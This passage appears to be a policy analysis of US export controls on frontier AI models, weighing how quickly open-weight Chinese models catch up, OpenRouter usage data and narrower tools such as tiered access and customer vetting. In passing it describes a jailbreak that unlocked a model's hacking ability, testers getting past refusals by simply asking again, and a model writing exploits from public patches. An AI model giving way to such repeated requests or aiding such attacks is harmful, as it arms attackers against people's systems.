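Suppose a government stops a foreign company from using a closed model. Let L be the number of months between that model's release and the first open-weight model that does the company's work equally well, and let D be the number of months before the government acts. Then:

time denied ≤ L − D

The government acted three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, so D was close to zero. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in early November. If the order had stayed in force, it would have kept foreigners from Fable 5's general level of ability for at most about five months. It would have kept them from its level of hacking ability for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that in mid-October, when Fable 5 was four months old, the best open-weight model still performed at hacking like closed models from six or seven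 months earlier.

This limit depends on several assumptions, most importantly that denying access doesn't change L. If Chinese developers need American models' answers to improve their own models, cutting them off delays the substitute, and the government gains more time than the formula allows. The agencies that accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers presumably believe this. Nobody has measured the effect, and it will be harder to isolate because the new limits on rented chips arrived at about the same time as better defenses against distillation.

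The formula also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. Alibaba already sells one of its large models, Qwen3-Max, only through an API. If other companies did the same, foreigners could still pay to use Chinese models, but Beijing could cut off their access. Third, the formula depends on users being able to run the models they download. A large model needs expensive servers, but users can also pay a hosting company to run it. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* counts more than 40 companies offering DeepSeek's most popular model on a single platform.

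A denial can also gain less than L − D, because people find ways around it. Resellers had been supplying Chinese customers with Claude long before June 2026, despite Anthropic's rules.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download something as good. A government that restricted each new model in turn could keep some attackers several months behind permanently. But the delay helps only if defenders use it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not reached users. Restricting access to Claude doesn't help much when an older, downloadable model is good enough to exploit a slow update.

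### The case against restraint

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued two weeks after the Fable 5 order that open-weight models had made it pointless to restrict the most dangerous American model. Kimi K3's hacking results a month later suggest his claim was premature. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done before. The network had no defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected bank.

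Opponents can also argue that foreign use of a served model is safer than foreign use of a downloaded one, because the developer can monitor a served model's users and cut them off. If a hacker in Minsk switches from Claude to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, Anthropic loses its chance to notice him. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

That only matters if he would have used Claude for the dangerous part of his work and Anthropic would have caught him. A careful spy would probably avoid an American server. The distillation campaigns suggest that some people with a lot to hide do use models on a provider's servers, but also that the provider can take months to find them all. The argument is fairly good for criminals and amateurs, but much weaker for a rival laboratory, which gets most of what it wants before anyone closes its accounts.

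Anthropic's shutdown in June had already shown how hard it is to check nationality. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) adds that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of those engineers out of their own models. That overstates the effect, because many of the foreign-born are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules treat as Americans. But even if a ban locked out far fewer engineers, they could include people whom a laboratory can't easily replace.

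Graylin and Rosenwasser also make the clearest argument that restrictions drive customers away. In their view, Washington taught other governments and foreign companies in June that depending on American AI is a risk, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese. They describe three models as responses to the order: a Japanese model whose makers advertised it as free from the risk of export controls, an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

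The advertising may have been a response, but a large model takes more than a few days to build. The other examples, national models from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that use Qwen, date from 2025. American models also underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model, according to the National Law Review. The argument about trust is still plausible, but there is little evidence so far of how many customers left.

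### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

OpenRouter is a platform where developers can reach models from many companies through a single account. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that American restrictions may have accelerated the change by forcing China to build cheap, open models.

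OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models or switch between them, which makes them unusually sensitive to price. Its data excludes people using the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a large cloud provider. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, says the platform is far from representing the whole market. Fedasiuk's claim that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work needs much broader evidence than OpenRouter's data.

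The share also depends on how one counts. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that customers used 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, including 86.7 trillion on Chinese models and 19 trillion on American ones. Other countries' models can't account for much of the remaining 66 trillion, since JDN puts France's Mistral at only 0.6% of the year's traffic. The national totals probably cover only the models near the top of the ranking.

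| How one counts the week of October 5 to 11 | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| All requests | About 48% |
| All tokens, counting only the identified Chinese ones | About 50% |
| Only tokens identified as Chinese or American | About 82% |

The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3% of requests. By that count, the Chinese and American companies were fairly close.

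Cheap models would have a much smaller share of use if it were measured by spending instead of tokens. The same article gives DeepSeek's lowest price as 15 cents per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who spent the same amount on input for each would send DeepSeek 93% of the tokens. Programs that work through long tasks by themselves use so many tokens that their owners have a strong reason to choose the cheaper model.

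The timing of the Chinese lead doesn't fit a reaction to the June order. JDN dates the start of the lasting lead to about March 19, 2026, almost three months before the order. CNBC, as quoted by Global Times, put the Chinese share at 6% to 13% in February, and Washington introduced no new limit on access to models between February and March 19. JDN attributes much of the rise to a wave of cheap and capable Chinese releases. DeepSeek V4 came out in late April, too late to explain the change in March, but it helps explain why the share had reached nearly two-thirds by July.

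Free models contributed too, though JDN estimates that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic over the year. A free model from MiniMax was the third most popular on the platform in one week of October, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. The Chinese share stayed high through the autumn and was about 53% of all tokens in the week to November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

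The claim that controls backfired is hardest to reconcile with American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and can be freely adapted. Apart from the 18 days in June, Washington had not denied these companies anything. The committee also concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly suggests that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Both explanations concern the products American companies chose to sell.

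A weaker version of the claim may still be right. Chip controls gave Chinese developers a reason to make their models efficient, and being unable to sell the best model gave them a reason to offer an open one. OpenRouter's figures fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if Chinese companies had used low prices to enter a market that Americans already dominated. A shift to Chinese models among foreign customers, but not American ones, in the weeks after June 12 would be better evidence.

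### Whether access discourages rivals

Some opponents of export controls argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on American products. A customer who can buy a good American product has less reason to pay for a worse Chinese one, so Chinese suppliers earn less and improve more slowly. The Trump administration gave this as a reason for allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026.

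The evidence from chip sales is discouraging, because a government that sees dependence as a danger can refuse to buy. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the sales did not appear to be altering China's push to make its own AI hardware and software. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them.

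There is little direct evidence on whether access to American models discourages Chinese companies from building their own, because the leading American developers never sold freely in China. But Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent kept developing their own models while buying American ones through their Singapore subsidiaries, and Alibaba allegedly used Claude to improve Qwen. Access seems to help AI developers build models more than it replaces the need to build them.

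The argument works better for ordinary customers. When OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic in 2024, Zhipu and Alibaba competed for the developers it turned away. Every customer they won brought revenue and real user questions to learn from. Refusing to sell to a shipping company in Shanghai would probably do more to create a rival than selling to it. But the Chinese government keeps American chatbots from the Chinese public, so American companies couldn't have captured most of that market whatever the US government allowed.

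### What the years before 2024 prove

Before 2024, American companies built a worldwide business in closed models without export licenses and without China. This doesn't show that unrestricted access is safe, because the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen in models came only in April 2026.

Those years also don't show what happens when Chinese companies have unrestricted access, since OpenAI and Anthropic never offered it. Supporters of controls who blame Washington's inaction for Chinese progress have to explain what a government ban would have stopped that the companies' own rules did not. Opponents can't credit the inaction for American success, because no government had tried anything else.

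### Two tests for control

Hoefer distinguishes two ways for a government to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The first is to judge how much the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. If it adds very little, restricting it costs American companies sales and protects almost nobody. The second is to consider only whether the model has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. This test is easier to apply and lets officials act before they are certain, but almost every frontier model has some dangerous capability.

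Anthropic claimed that other available models could reproduce the attack in the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported. If so, the jailbreak was a poor reason to restrict Fable 5 under the added-risk test. But Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the best American models were still far ahead at hacking without their safeguards. Someone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore probably have gained a lot of hacking ability.

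The added risk therefore depended on how much of the underlying model's ability a jailbreak could unlock. That was a reason to make Anthropic repair the safeguards, and perhaps to keep the model offline until it had. It was a weak reason to restrict access by nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The test's result is clearer for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

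Fable 5 easily meets the capability test, because it could find security flaws and write code to exploit them. Several other American models that the government left on sale could do this too, and so could GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. An American export rule can't take it off the market. If the government had applied the capability test consistently, it would have restricted much of the American industry while leaving foreigners a free model with a similar kind of ability.

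Hoefer doubts that the government has the expertise to judge added risk. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are reassuring, at least for hacking, because they compare Chinese models with American ones on the same tasks. But he finds no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions, so nobody can tell which test the government applied to Fable 5.

### Options between a ban and open access

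A government that finds a worldwide ban too blunt has several narrower tools. They deal with different dangers.

| Option | Works best against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | False accounts and resellers | Front companies, and real people who lend their accounts |
| Tiered access | Dangerous requests, whoever makes them | Jailbreaks, and distillation of ordinary skills |
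| Trusted partners | Misuse of the few most dangerous models | Nothing in principle, but it shuts out defenders who are not on the list |
| Sanctions on named firms | Known offenders that do business abroad | New front companies, and whatever the firm has already copied |

A government could require model providers to **identify their customers**, as Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024. It might spare ordinary users by requiring checks only above a certain volume of use, but that would miss a lot. The fake accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June averaged only about 1,150 exchanges each over the spring, as many as a busy programmer could send. To catch such accounts, a provider would have to check ordinary users too, or link the fake accounts to each other through payments and network addresses.

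Under tiered access, everyone can use a version of the model with strong safeguards, but only vetted users get its full abilities. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. The approach follows from the older idea of structured access. It avoids most of the problems with restricting access by nationality, because a Canadian hospital and an American one can both use the safer version. It does little to prevent distillation, since a rival can learn a great deal from the model's answers to harmless programming questions.

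Trusted partners are the top tier, and the government helps choose them. A list of a hundred or so organizations is short enough to check each one properly. The first list, in June, included only American organizations, although British and Korean companies also have software to protect. An open application process, with published criteria and a right to appeal, would address much of the criticism, but large companies would still have an advantage in getting onto such lists.

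Fedasiuk would rather sanction named firms that use fraud on an industrial scale than ban distillation. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large American companies from everyone else. Sanctions leave ordinary foreign customers alone and require officials to identify an offender, but they come after the damage is done and depend on evidence that companies and agencies have so far mostly kept to themselves.

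Officials have also considered restricting Chinese models inside the United States. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the administration dropped several such plans in 2025, but the idea returned after Kimi K3. David Sacks accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Unlike limits on foreign access to Claude, which target foreigners, a ban on Kimi or GLM would first hurt the American companies that chose those models for their price.
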